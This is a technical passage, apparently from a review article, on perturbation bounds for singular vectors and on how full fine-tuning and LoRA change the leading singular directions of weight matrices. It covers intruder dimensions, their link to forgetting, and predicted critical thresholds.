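None of the 9,840 scans of real layers described in the next section met even the requirement that ‖ΔW‖ be smaller than the gap.

The variant that Yu, Wang and Samworth propose removes this requirement. For symmetric matrices, it is

‖sin Θ‖_F ≤ 2·min(√k·‖ΔW‖, ‖ΔW‖_F) / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared sines of all k principal angles, which equals √(k(1 − overlap)). The overlap is therefore at least 1 − 4(‖ΔW‖/gap)², where the gap is between two eigenvalues of the base matrix. This form suits statisticians, who often make assumptions about the true matrix but see only a noisy version of it.

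Yu, Wang and Samworth also give a version for singular vectors, with σₖ² − σₖ₊₁² in the denominator and an extra factor of 2σ₁ + ‖ΔW‖ in the numerator. This bound can be much looser when σ₁ is far above σₖ. If σ₁ is 10 and both σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are close to 1, it limits the sine of a typical principal angle to about 20 times ‖ΔW‖/gap.

### What the gap implies for similarity scores

A low matched-vector cosine may mean only that two singular values were nearly equal, as in the last row of the 2-by-2 table. If two singular values are exactly equal, their singular vectors are not unique, because any perpendicular pair in the shared plane is a valid choice.

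Nearly equal eigenvalues arise naturally in language data. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied the eigenvectors of similarity matrices between word representations from the older word2vec method and the language model Gemma 2B. For a small family tree of organisms, the second eigenvector separates animals from plants. In their theory, the third and fourth have equal eigenvalues because separating birds from fish and separating flowers from trees are equivalent splits in the hierarchy. An eigenvector computed from real data can therefore mix the two splits, and a little noise can change the mixture. The study examined word similarities rather than a layer's weights, but singular vectors of any matrix are unstable in the same way when their singular values are nearly equal.

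Nearly equal singular values can also affect methods that keep only the leading terms of a matrix's singular value decomposition. With a gap of 0.001 in the 2-by-2 example, the first term, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, changes by about 0.70 in spectral norm, although the whole matrix changes by only 0.01, because the change in the second term nearly cancels the change in the first. Comparing only the first terms would therefore overstate the change in the matrix by a factor of about 70.

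Subspace overlap avoids this problem when all the near-equal singular values are on the same side of the cutoff, but a fixed k can also fall between two of them. If the 32nd and 33rd directions trade places, the overlap at k = 32 drops to 31/32, or 0.969. The score would be the same if fine-tuning replaced one of the leading directions with an entirely new one. Reporting σₖ − σₖ₊₁ and ‖ΔW‖ beside the overlap would help distinguish these cases, as would checking whether the score recovers at a slightly larger k.

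Conversely, a high overlap may mean only that the gap was large. Suppose a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has one singular value of 100 and all the others equal to 1. By Wedin's theorem, any update with a spectral norm of up to 5 leaves the top-1 overlap at 0.997 or higher. An update that reverses the sign of every term in the singular value decomposition except the largest has a spectral norm of only 2, yet its Frobenius norm is 1.08 times that of the base matrix. Anyone who knew the gap could have predicted the high overlap without looking at the fine-tuned model.

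Results are more informative when the gap makes them surprising. If the overlap is high even though the gap is much smaller than ‖ΔW‖, the update must do very little to link the leading subspace with the directions just below the cutoff. If a leading subspace has turned even though the gap is large, the update can't have been small. Rearranging Wedin's theorem gives ‖ΔW‖ ≥ gap × s/(1 + s), where s is the sine of the largest principal angle. For example, with a gap of 0.5 and an angle of 37°, the spectral norm of the update must be at least 0.19.

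### What the theorems do not cover

All of these results give upper bounds on rotation. When the update exceeds the gap, they allow a large rotation but do not predict one. For example, doubling every entry of a matrix is an update as large as the matrix itself, but it rotates no singular vector. This is because only the part of the update that links the leading subspace with the rest of the space can rotate that subspace, as the identity behind the Davis–Kahan theorem shows. The changes of strength and sign in the previous section rotate nothing, so a small rotation is not evidence that the update was small.

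The theorems also contain no information about behavior, because they involve two matrices but no prompts, input distribution or later layers. For a given input x, a layer's output changes by ΔW·x, which doesn't depend on the gap. Wedin's theorem can help explain why RLVR turns the leading singular vectors so little, as a later section discusses, but it can't establish that a model's answers have stayed the same.

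Even as descriptions of geometry, the theorems can mislead when a matrix has many small singular values close together. Li notes that classical bounds depend on the absolute gap, which can make them far too pessimistic for such clusters. Singular values of 0.002 and 0.001 differ by a factor of two, but their absolute gap is only 0.001. Relative perturbation theory measures the gap in proportion to the values, which gives better bounds for updates that rescale a matrix than for updates of arbitrary form.

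### Worst-case updates and random ones

The classical bounds hold for every update of a given size, including one designed to rotate the leading subspace as far as possible. Tran and Vu (2025) explain in *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* that the worst case occurs only when the update and the base matrix interact in a special way. The 2-by-2 update is an example because it only links the two directions. Most updates of the same size would link them less strongly.

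A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of random noise, with independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation 1, has a spectral norm of about 128, but the strength with which it links any two directions chosen in advance is typically about 1. The rotation of singular vectors depends much more on the second number, but the classical theorems use the first, so their bound on the rotation grows with the square root of the matrix's dimension. *Singular Subspace Perturbation Bounds via Rectangular Random Matrix Diffusions* (2024) notes this growth and derives tighter bounds.

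Research on this problem goes back at least to *Singular vectors under random perturbation* (2010), which showed that better estimates are possible when the noise is random and the base matrix has low rank. Its main example was noise made of independent entries of 1 and −1. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*, developed this approach further. In the form that Tran and Vu quote, their bound holds with high probability and is

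sin θ_max ≤ C√k · ( ‖E‖/σₖ + √r·L/(σₖ − σₖ₊₁) + ‖E‖²/(σₖ(σₖ − σₖ₊₁)) )

Here E is the noise, r is the rank of the base matrix and C is a fixed constant. L measures how strongly the noise maps any one of the base matrix's input directions onto any one of its output directions, taking the largest value over all such pairs. The first term compares the noise with the singular value σₖ instead of with the gap, which is often much smaller than σₖ. The gap still appears in the other two terms, but L is usually tiny compared with ‖E‖, and the last term also has σₖ in its denominator.

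Suppose, for example, that a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has rank 4, its k-th singular value is 100 and the gap below that value is 1. Suppose also that the Gaussian noise has spectral norm 1. The classical theorems then guarantee nothing, because the noise is as large as the gap. The three terms in the new bound are 0.01, about 0.03 and 0.01, so even multiplied by a moderate constant, the bound would rule out a large rotation.

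Later work has extended the bounds. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) bounds the rotation under a broad family of measures, and also bounds the change in individual entries of the singular vectors. Even random noise can erase a direction if it is large enough. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) describes a known threshold effect in which, under some assumptions, the new leading eigenvector is completely random once the spectral norm of Gaussian noise reaches the largest eigenvalue of the base matrix.

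Fine-tuning meets neither of the main assumptions behind these improvements. Measurements by Wang and colleagues show that weight matrices are not close to low rank. The update is also not random, because training computes it from the base weights and the data. It might link the leading directions with the rest more or less strongly than noise would. The bounds for random noise are therefore better suited as a baseline. A researcher can add a random matrix of the same size as the update to the base weights and see whether fine-tuning turned the leading subspace more or less than the noise did.

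Whether two updates are the same size depends on the norm. The relative update size uses the Frobenius norm, while the rotation theorems mostly use the spectral norm. Yu, Wang and Samworth note that the spectral norm can be much smaller than the Frobenius norm in large matrices. For a random 4,096-by-4,096 update, it is about 1/32 of the Frobenius norm, because the update spreads over thousands of directions. The two norms are equal for an update of rank 1, and for a LoRA update of rank 8, the spectral norm is at least 35% of the Frobenius norm. At the same relative update size, the LoRA update is therefore at least 11 times as strong along its main direction as the random update is along its own. This makes the LoRA update far more likely to exceed the spectral gap, or even some of the leading singular values, in which case it can enter the top k as a new direction.

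## When fine-tuning adds a new dominant direction

LoRA confines an update to a few directions, and training can make one of them strong enough to appear among the fine-tuned matrix's leading singular vectors. Comparing singular vectors before and after fine-tuning reveals the new direction, which often accompanies a loss of earlier abilities. But an update creates a new leading direction only if its strength exceeds a threshold, and full fine-tuning usually stays far below it.

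### Counting intruder dimensions

Intruder dimensions are leading output directions (singular vectors) of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity to every output direction of the base matrix is below a chosen threshold ε. Shuttleworth and colleagues check the k strongest output directions of each fine-tuned matrix, usually with k = 10, and add up the counts across all the model's weight matrices.

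The comparison covers every base direction, so a base direction that moves from 500th place to third is not an intruder, although it would lower the subspace overlap. An intruder usually lowers the overlap too, but only to about 0.97 if it displaces one of the top 32 directions.

Shuttleworth and colleagues applied the algorithm to RoBERTa-base, a small model that they fine-tuned on six classification tasks, and to 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that others had fine-tuned on math, code or instruction following. In LLaMA2-7B they found intruders at LoRA ranks up to 256. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none among their ten strongest directions, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9, a range in which directions easily count as intruders. At the much higher rank of 2,048, a LoRA model trained on math had no intruders and looked much like the fully fine-tuned one.

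In one case, the difference also shrinks when the search goes beyond the top ten directions. For LLaMA2-7B trained on code, full fine-tuning and LoRA produced similar numbers of unfamiliar directions across the whole matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that code is so different from ordinary text that both methods have to change the model a lot.

Intruders form gradually. In one matrix tracked through training, the intruder's singular value grew and moved up the list of singular values, while its direction kept changing. Intruders also depend on how the update is scaled. LoRA multiplies its update by a constant, α/r, where r is the rank. With α fixed at 8, even high-rank versions of RoBERTa had intruders, while with α = 2r, rank 64 produced few or none. Test accuracy was about the same under both settings.

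Wang and colleagues propose a definition that can give a very different count. They keep the fewest leading base directions that account for a chosen share of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm, and call a fine-tuned direction an intruder only if almost none of it lies in the space those directions span. If the share is high enough for that space to cover most of the dimensions, a random direction in a square matrix will lie mostly inside it and will not be an intruder, even though its cosine similarity to every base direction is close to zero. The results below all use the cosine definition.

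### Do intruders cause forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting mainly as the increase in a model's prediction error on samples of its pretraining text. They trained RoBERTa with LoRA at several learning rates and found a rank correlation of 0.97 between the number of intruders and forgetting. For LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. Neither model showed a significant relationship between intruders and accuracy on the new task. However, intruders and forgetting both tend to increase during training, so the correlation alone does not establish that one causes the other.

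They therefore changed the intruders directly. In each matrix that had any, they took the strongest one and multiplied its singular value by λ:

W = W(base) + ΔW + (λ − 1)σ̃ᵢũᵢṽᵢᵀ

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder's term. The table shows the resulting changes in task accuracy and in the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused, each as a percentage of its original value.

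| Model, task and LoRA rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% |
| RoBERTa, entailment, 8 | −0.2% | −14.5% | −1.9% | −23.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B, math, 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, math, 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code, 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

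Moderately scaling down the intruders removed much of the forgetting with little loss of performance on the new task. However, the rank-16 math model lost 15% of its accuracy at λ = 0.3, which suggests the intruders can be useful. Strengthening them (λ above 1) increased forgetting.

As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened a neighboring singular vector that came from the base model and had a similar singular value. Forgetting increased, which rules out the idea that weakening any strong direction helps. But weakening an intruder also undoes part of the update, which might reduce forgetting by itself. The control doesn't test this, because weakening a base direction damages something that pretraining built. A tighter control would undo an equally large part of the update that contains no intruder.

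Intruder counts also don't reliably predict which training method causes more forgetting. In most of these experiments, full fine-tuning caused more forgetting than LoRA, although it produced almost no intruders. LoRA caused more when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. The LoRA models accumulated intruders, and their performance on earlier tasks fell faster than the fully fine-tuned model's.

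Other sequential training experiments contradict this result. In a four-task sequence with RoBERTa-base, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 1.7% forgetting with LoRA and 24.2% with full fine-tuning. It applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices, while Shuttleworth and colleagues adapted every linear layer, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. The LoRA model also had lower average accuracy at the end (59.3% compared with 64.8%), so its lower forgetting was partly due to having learned less.

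*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) shows that a lower learning rate can make full fine-tuning learn less and forget less, as LoRA does. When its experiments included a range of learning rates, full fine-tuning generally offered a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than LoRA.

### The critical strength

Shuttleworth and colleagues use a toy case to explain how intruders arise. They add a random direction to a matrix, with a strength greater than the matrix's largest singular value. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every existing singular vector, so the added direction becomes an intruder with the largest singular value. A weaker addition can also create one.

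The exact threshold comes from random matrix theory. In *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) studied how adding a rank-1 term θuvᵀ affects a large random matrix W. Here θ is the term's strength, u is its output direction and v is its input direction. In the simplest case, W is a d-by-d matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation s. The largest singular value of W is then close to 2s√d, the edge of the spectrum, and the threshold for θ is half of that, s√d.

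Below the critical strength, the largest singular value stays at the edge, and the leading singular vectors have essentially no component along u or v. Above it, a new singular value separates from the rest. For large d,

σ̃₁ ≈ θ + s²d/θ and (uᵀũ₁)² ≈ 1 − s²d/θ²

| Strength θ, in units of s√d | Largest singular value, in units of s√d | Cosine between u and the leading output direction |
|---|---|---|
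| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
| 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| 3.0 | 3.33 | 0.94 |

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with s = 0.02, the edge is at 2.56 and the critical strength is 1.28. The matrix's Frobenius norm is about 82, so a rank-1 update with 1.6% of that norm reaches the critical strength.

The threshold follows from the equations that define a singular value. Suppose the new matrix has a singular value z above all those of W, with singular vectors ũ and ṽ. Then

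Wṽ + θ(vᵀṽ)u = zũ and Wᵀũ + θ(uᵀũ)v = zṽ

We can solve these separately along each singular direction of W. A random unit vector has a squared component of about 1/d along every one of them, which reduces the solution to

uᵀũ = θφ(z)·vᵀṽ and vᵀṽ = θφ(z)·uᵀũ, where φ(z) = (1/d) Σᵢ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

For nonzero components, both equations can hold only if φ(z) = 1/θ. The function φ falls as z moves away from the spectrum, so a stronger update puts the new singular value farther out. As z approaches the edge of the Gaussian spectrum from above, φ rises toward a limit of 1/(s√d). If θ is smaller than s√d, 1/θ exceeds this limit, so no singular value separates from the spectrum.

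The threshold therefore depends on how densely the singular values of W cluster near the largest one. If they all equal 1, φ grows without limit as z approaches 1, so the threshold is zero. Any rank-1 addition in a random position then creates a singular value separate from the rest. For example, an addition of strength 0.5 raises the largest singular value from 1 to 1.28.

### Predicting thresholds in language models

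Weight matrices are not Gaussian noise, but the same calculation works with their measured singular values. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, use it to predict the critical strength θ* for each matrix from the base weights alone:

θ* = 1/√D(z₀), where D(z) = φ(z)·(c·φ(z) + (1 − c)/z)

Here c is the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer side, and φ averages over all its singular values. For a square matrix, c is 1 and the formula reduces to θ* = 1/φ(z₀).

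The point z₀ has to lie slightly above the largest singular value, σ₁, because φ is infinite at σ₁ itself, but the researcher must choose how far above. When Xie and Alanwar moved z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁, the predicted threshold of a typical matrix varied by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in their five decoder models without mixture-of-experts layers. The prediction is therefore only moderately precise, though it needs no fitting to training results.

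Multiplying a LoRA update with spectral norm ‖ΔW‖ by θ*/‖ΔW‖ should bring it to the threshold. If this critical multiplier is 3, the update could triple in strength before creating an intruder. A value below 1 means the update has probably created one already.

Xie and Alanwar tested this on 18 LoRA adapters (files that hold a trained update) for seven base models. The base models were five transformers of various designs, one mixture-of-experts transformer and Mamba, a language model without attention. They scanned each of the 9,840 adapted matrices, multiplying its update by 25 values over a hundredfold range and recording the first value at which an intruder appeared among the top ten directions, with ε = 0.5. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82.2% of scans.

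That figure is less impressive than it sounds because thresholds within one adapter are similar. Xie and Alanwar found that guessing the adapter's median measured threshold for every matrix would succeed 83% of the time. But that guess requires the scans that the formula is meant to replace, and it doesn't distinguish between matrices. Within an adapter, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured thresholds. Given one matrix with an intruder at the trained strength and one without, the formula ranked the pair correctly 89% of the time on average.

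The toy condition that compares the update with σ₁ ranked matrices slightly better than the main formula (correlation 0.72), but it was within a factor of two less often (71% of scans). The main formula does badly when a few isolated singular values lie far above the others, because it measures from the largest one. Ignoring these outliers raised the average correlation to 0.90. Taking the geometric mean of the two versions put 98% of predictions within a factor of two. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing their results, but it did equally well on six adapters that other people trained.

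Real intruders usually appeared earlier than predicted, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. The formula assumes a single, randomly placed direction, but a trained update has several directions that are not randomly placed, and any of them may cross first. Correcting for both differences removed most of the error.

Xie and Alanwar also tested whether Wedin's theorem could usefully limit how far the leading directions rotate. Their test required the update's spectral norm to be less than half the spectral gap. They planned to rely on the theorem if at least 30% of scans met this condition, but none did. Many of the same matrices had no intruders at the trained strength, so their leading directions had survived even though the gap was too small for the theorem to guarantee it.

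### Forgetting above the threshold

At the trained strength, rank-256 adapters created intruders in 91% of Mistral 7B's matrices, 45% of Mamba's, between 8% and 17% in Qwen and Llama, and none in OLMo 2. To see how intruders relate to forgetting, Xie and Alanwar gradually strengthened whole adapters and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

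For a Llama adapter with a median critical multiplier of 1.74, perplexity was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. For a Qwen adapter with a median of 3.80, perplexity rose only to 7.8 at four times the trained strength. Across 16 adapters, the median critical multiplier had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the multiplier at which perplexity first exceeded 1.5 times the base model's. Part of this correlation arises because doubling an adapter's strength halves both the multiplier needed to produce an intruder and the one needed to raise perplexity to a given level.

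A second experiment held the total size of the change fixed. Xie and Alanwar took the Mistral adapter at twice its trained strength and divided the matrices into those predicted to be above the threshold and those predicted to be below it. Applying the update only to the first group raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while applying an update with the same total Frobenius norm to the second group raised it to 39.

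The contrast is enormous, but the groups were very unequal. The formula put 221 of the adapter's 224 matrices above threshold, leaving only three below. Xie and Alanwar regard the result as conservative, since matching the norm pushes some matrices in the weaker group past their own thresholds. But the test also compares damage to nearly the whole model with damage to three matrices. The Qwen test is more balanced, with 143 matrices above threshold and 53 below at four times the trained strength. Perplexity increased by 4.20 for the group above threshold and 2.69 for the group below, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio for Llama was about 1.5.

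The threshold still seems useful for choosing training settings. Halving the learning rate for the Mistral adapter cut the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27% and the increase in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.12. Accuracy on math problems rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. The same change made little difference for Qwen, which was already well below the threshold.

All of these tests measure forgetting, either as worse prediction of ordinary text or as lower scores on general benchmarks. Neither Shuttleworth and colleagues nor Xie and Alanwar tested whether intruders affect refusals or other safety behavior.

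### Active updates below the threshold

An update below the threshold can still change what a matrix does. In the Gaussian example with d = 4,096 and s = 0.02, a rank-1 update of strength 0.64 is at half the critical value and has a relative update size of 0.8%. For the input v, the base matrix produces an output of length about 1.28. The update adds a component of length 0.64 in a nearly perpendicular direction, which turns the output by about 27°. However, the largest singular value stays at the edge, and u does not appear among the leading output directions.

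The leading subspace barely moves either, because the update typically links two singular directions of the base matrix with a strength of only 0.64/4,096, or about 0.00016. The change mainly affects inputs with a large component along v, and it barely shows up in a comparison of the strongest directions.

Full fine-tuning stays below the critical strength for adding a new dominant direction. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data and for the same number of steps as their LoRA adapters, and both methods reached similar task performance. The strongest part of the full update outside the base model's leading subspace was typically 0.5% of the critical strength in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. All 420 matrices were below the critical strength, and at most 0.5% of them contained an intruder.

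Xie and Alanwar attribute this to dispersal, since the full updates spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. Dispersal probably explains only part of this. Spreading a rank-1 update evenly over 385 directions without changing its Frobenius norm weakens each direction by a factor of about 20. The updates were 100 to 200 times below threshold, so they were probably also small or largely within the base model's leading subspace.

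A synthetic experiment separates the effects of dispersal and position. Xie and Alanwar gave about 24 Qwen matrices artificial updates with the same Frobenius norm, twice the critical strength:

- A single random direction created intruders in every matrix, at half the update's full strength, exactly as predicted.
- Spreading the update over 16 random directions raised the strength at which intruders appeared by a factor of three.
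- Updates along the base matrix's leading directions created no intruders at any strength, whether concentrated or spread out.
- A single direction aligned with the weaker base directions produced a new outlying singular value, but its vector resembled an existing one and so was not an intruder.

An intruder count of zero can therefore result from a weak update, a dispersed one, or a strong one along the base model's existing directions.

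Dispersed updates can also reduce accuracy on unrelated tasks. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fully fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on seven tasks each and tested them on nine unrelated benchmarks. In 30 of the 126 combinations, accuracy fell by at least three percentage points. They then decomposed each update ΔW and kept only the directions whose singular values exceeded a cutoff, which for a square matrix was about 2.86 times the update's median singular value. On average, this recovered 81% of the lost accuracy and kept 97% of the accuracy on the new task.

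Much of the damage thus seems to come from the update's many weak directions, which are the least likely to become leading directions of the fine-tuned matrix. Moving all the weights part of the way back toward the base model recovered nearly as much, 76%, with the same accuracy on the new task. The spectral method was more clearly better at preserving improvements on other benchmarks, keeping 73% of the gains, compared with 56% for moving all the weights back. Abro and Tahir also report that their repair, which used no safety data, restored safety behavior that fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened.

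## What measurements on base and fine-tuned models show

Published measurements of how far fine-tuning moves a model's leading singular directions range from subspace overlaps above 0.99 to values close to chance. Two studies of LLaMA3-8B seem to reach opposite conclusions. Differences in the metric, the number of directions compared (k) and the size of the update explain much of the disagreement.

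### The published figures

The highest overlaps come from models that process ordinary photographs. Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *CERSA*, fully fine-tuned the image classifier ViT-Large on eight datasets and found overlaps of at least 0.9955 in its query, key and value matrices. For each matrix, they set k to the number of directions needed to account for 95% of its squared Frobenius norm. Their own fine-tuning method uses subspaces chosen the same way, and its number of trainable parameters implies that k was typically about 380 out of 1,024. Random subspaces of that size would overlap by 0.37, so the result is far above chance. However, the overlap would still be 0.997 if one of the 380 directions were entirely new.

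With k = 32, Turkoglu and colleagues found similarly high overlaps in three models pretrained on ordinary images, but averages of only about 0.55 in eight models pretrained on satellite data. The lowest value was 0.07, in the feed-forward layers of the CROMA model after it was fine-tuned to classify crops.

Most measurements on language models are matched-vector cosines. Yu and colleagues compared 18 language models with versions fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *PiCa* (Hwang, Cho and Kim, 2025) and *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) both report measurements on LLaMA3-8B fine-tuned on commonsense questions. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) compares Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two descendants, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on long worked solutions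 from a stronger model.

| Study | Model and training | Matrices | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | ViT-Large, full fine-tuning on eight image datasets | Query, key, value | Overlap, k about 380 | 0.9955 to 0.9996 |
| Turkoglu and colleagues | Three ordinary-image models, full fine-tuning on four benchmarks | Attention; feed-forward | Overlap, k = 32 | 0.986; 0.990 |
| Turkoglu and colleagues | Eight satellite-data models, full fine-tuning on five benchmarks | Attention; feed-forward | Overlap, k = 32 | 0.543; 0.548 |
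| Yu and colleagues | 18 language and 14 vision models, fine-tuned as classifiers | Attention and feed-forward | Matched-vector cosine, mainly top 30 | High, especially for the leading vectors |
| Hwang and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B, commonsense questions | Query; key; value | Average matched-vector cosine, k not stated | 0.927; 0.998; 0.972 |
| Si and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B, full fine-tuning on commonsense questions | Query, key, value and two feed-forward matrices | Matched-vector cosine at each rank | Near 0 for the top vectors, high for the rest |
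| He and Cao | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, instruction tuning or training on worked solutions | Attention and feed-forward | Cosines between all pairs of vectors | Left and right vectors rotate together |

The overlaps and the matched-vector cosines can't be compared directly. At the same k, the overlap is at least the average squared matched-vector cosine, and it can be much higher because it doesn't fall when vectors move within the subspace. An average cosine of 0.927 therefore implies an overlap between 0.86 and 1, so the figures for LLaMA3-8B and ViT-Large may describe equally stable subspaces.

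### Two results for LLaMA3-8B

The disagreement over LLaMA3-8B is harder to explain, because both groups compared singular vectors of the same rank. Si and colleagues found that the strongest vectors had become nearly perpendicular to their base-model counterparts, while Hwang and colleagues report average similarities that are all above 0.92.

Both results could be correct if only a few vectors are perpendicular. Hwang and colleagues appear to average over all singular vectors, and a query matrix in this model has 4,096 of them. If ten turned by 90° and the rest stayed in place, the average similarity would still be 0.998. An average over all ranks is therefore a poor measure of change in the strongest directions.

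Hwang and colleagues' real evidence of stability is the matched-vector cosines. Another statistic they offer can't distinguish stable vectors from unrelated ones. They take the matrix of products between old and new singular vectors, subtract the identity matrix, and report that the resulting entries average close to zero. For query matrices, the average is −0.000244, or −1/4,096. The subtraction gives this figure whenever the products themselves average zero, as we would also expect from two random sets of perpendicular vectors.

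Si and colleagues interpret the low cosines at the top as new, task-specific directions, though a change of order could produce the same pattern. Suppose fine-tuning strengthens the 20th direction until it is the strongest. The 19 directions above it each move down one place, so the first 20 matched-vector cosines drop to 0 and all the later ones stay at 1. The overlap at k = 20 is still 1. Si and colleagues also found that the largest singular values grew, which fits either explanation.

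The best-match cosine would distinguish reordered directions from new ones because it ignores order, but Si and colleagues compared only vectors at the same position in the ordering. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' study of intruder dimensions, the leading directions of fully fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B models almost always had a close match somewhere in the base matrix. This makes reordering more plausible than new directions, although that study used a different model and different training data.

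In either case, the update must have been strong compared with the gaps between the largest singular values. A few of these values are often much larger than the others, so a weak update should disturb the lower-ranked vectors first. Yu and colleagues found that similarity did fall at lower ranks in their models, but Si and colleagues found the reverse.

A high learning rate could have made the update that strong and so caused the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues fully fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B for math, and the model scored 76.6% on a benchmark of grade-school problems, compared with 64.1% in an earlier paper. They suspect that the earlier experiment used a learning rate about ten times as high. However, they did not compare singular vectors at the two rates, and neither they nor Si and colleagues state the learning rate used in the fine-tuning on commonsense questions from which they computed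 their cosines.

The cosines may also differ between matrices because their singular values are spaced differently. In LLaMA3-8B, a key or value matrix has at most 1,024 nonzero singular values, while a query matrix can have up to 4,096. If the query matrix's values are closer together, an update of the same size will rotate its individual singular vectors further. This could account for some of the difference between the cosines of 0.927 for query matrices and 0.998 for key matrices, even if fine-tuning changed both equally.

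### Learning rate, update size and k

Turkoglu and colleagues measured how the learning rate affects the overlap. For DINOv3, a model pretrained on ordinary images, the overlap stayed above 0.93 across nearly a hundredfold range of learning rates, and accuracy peaked where the overlap was still above 0.99. For two of the satellite-data models, AnySat and Presto, the overlap fell from about 0.9 at the lowest learning rate to below 0.25 at rates ten to a hundred times higher.

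Presto's accuracy kept rising as its overlap fell, so its overlap was high at low learning rates only because it had not finished learning the task. AnySat was most accurate at an overlap of 0.24, but a lower learning rate gave it a much higher overlap and only slightly lower accuracy. A single overlap score therefore describes one training run and may not apply to the same model trained with other settings.

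The learning rate matters largely because it affects the size of the update. The relative update size averaged about 0.05 in the ordinary-image models and nearly 0.6 in the satellite-data models. Yu and colleagues likewise found that the leading vectors moved least when the update's largest singular value was small compared with the base matrix's. In a few cases the leading vectors hardly moved even though the two values were about equal, because the update was aligned with them.

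The overlap depends on more than the update's Frobenius norm. Turkoglu and colleagues report that random updates with the same norm changed the leading subspaces much less than fine-tuning did, probably because random updates are more dispersed.

Differences between the tasks do not fully explain the gap between the two groups of models either. Turkoglu and colleagues also fine-tuned both groups on the same satellite-image tasks with the same training procedure, using only the visible color channels. On a marine pollution detection task, DINOv3 kept an overlap of 0.972, while the satellite-data models ranged from 0.792 to 0.898. But DINOv2, its predecessor, kept only 0.613, so high overlap is not a general property of models trained on ordinary images.

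The choice of k made little difference for the ordinary-image models, whose overlaps stayed close to 1 at k = 32, 64 and 128. It made a large difference for Presto, whose token vectors have only 128 entries. At k = 32, Presto's overlap averaged about 0.72 in the attention layers, even though the update there was 1.4 times as large as the base weights. Random 32-dimensional subspaces of the same space would overlap by 0.25. When Turkoglu and colleagues reduced k to 4, in proportion to the model's width, Presto's overlap fell by 0.52.

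Averaging over layers can hide further differences. Yu and colleagues found more movement in deeper layers, while Turkoglu and colleagues found it mostly in the early and middle layers of the satellite-data models, possibly because early layers have to adapt to unfamiliar input, such as images from a new sensor, but can stay the same when only the task changes. Attention matrices were also more stable than feed-forward matrices in Yu and colleagues' models, so the very high figures from Ge and colleagues, which cover only attention matrices, may not represent the whole model.

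### Left and right vectors that rotate together

He and Cao found a regularity that no single similarity score would reveal. They calculated the cosines between every base output direction and every output direction of the trained model, then did the same for the input directions. The two tables of cosines were almost identical. They describe the change as one rotation Q applied to both sides, combined with a nearly uniform scaling α of the main singular values:

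W(fine-tuned) ≈ α·UQΣQᵀVᵀ

The scaling was less regular among the smallest singular values, and in the model trained on worked solutions it was larger in the attention output matrices than in the other matrices. For comparison, He and Cao examined a model with the same architecture but different pretraining data and found no regular pattern in the ratios of singular values. They conclude that the rotation accounts for the main change in function and that the scaling is a secondary effect, like adjusting the temperature that controls how random a model's outputs are.

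Other models do not always show such regular scaling. In most of the vision models that Yu and colleagues examined, the singular values of the last feed-forward layers changed by less than 3% overall. But in one model pretrained on images and text, they changed by 77% in one matrix and by more than 100% in the other.

Perturbation theory suggests a simple explanation for the joint rotation. Let a = uⱼᵀΔWvᵢ and b = uᵢᵀΔWvⱼ, which measure how strongly the update links two pairs of singular directions. For a small update, the output direction uᵢ turns toward uⱼ, and the input direction vᵢ turns toward vⱼ, by approximately

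(σᵢa + σⱼb)/(σᵢ² − σⱼ²) and (σⱼa + σᵢb)/(σᵢ² − σⱼ²)

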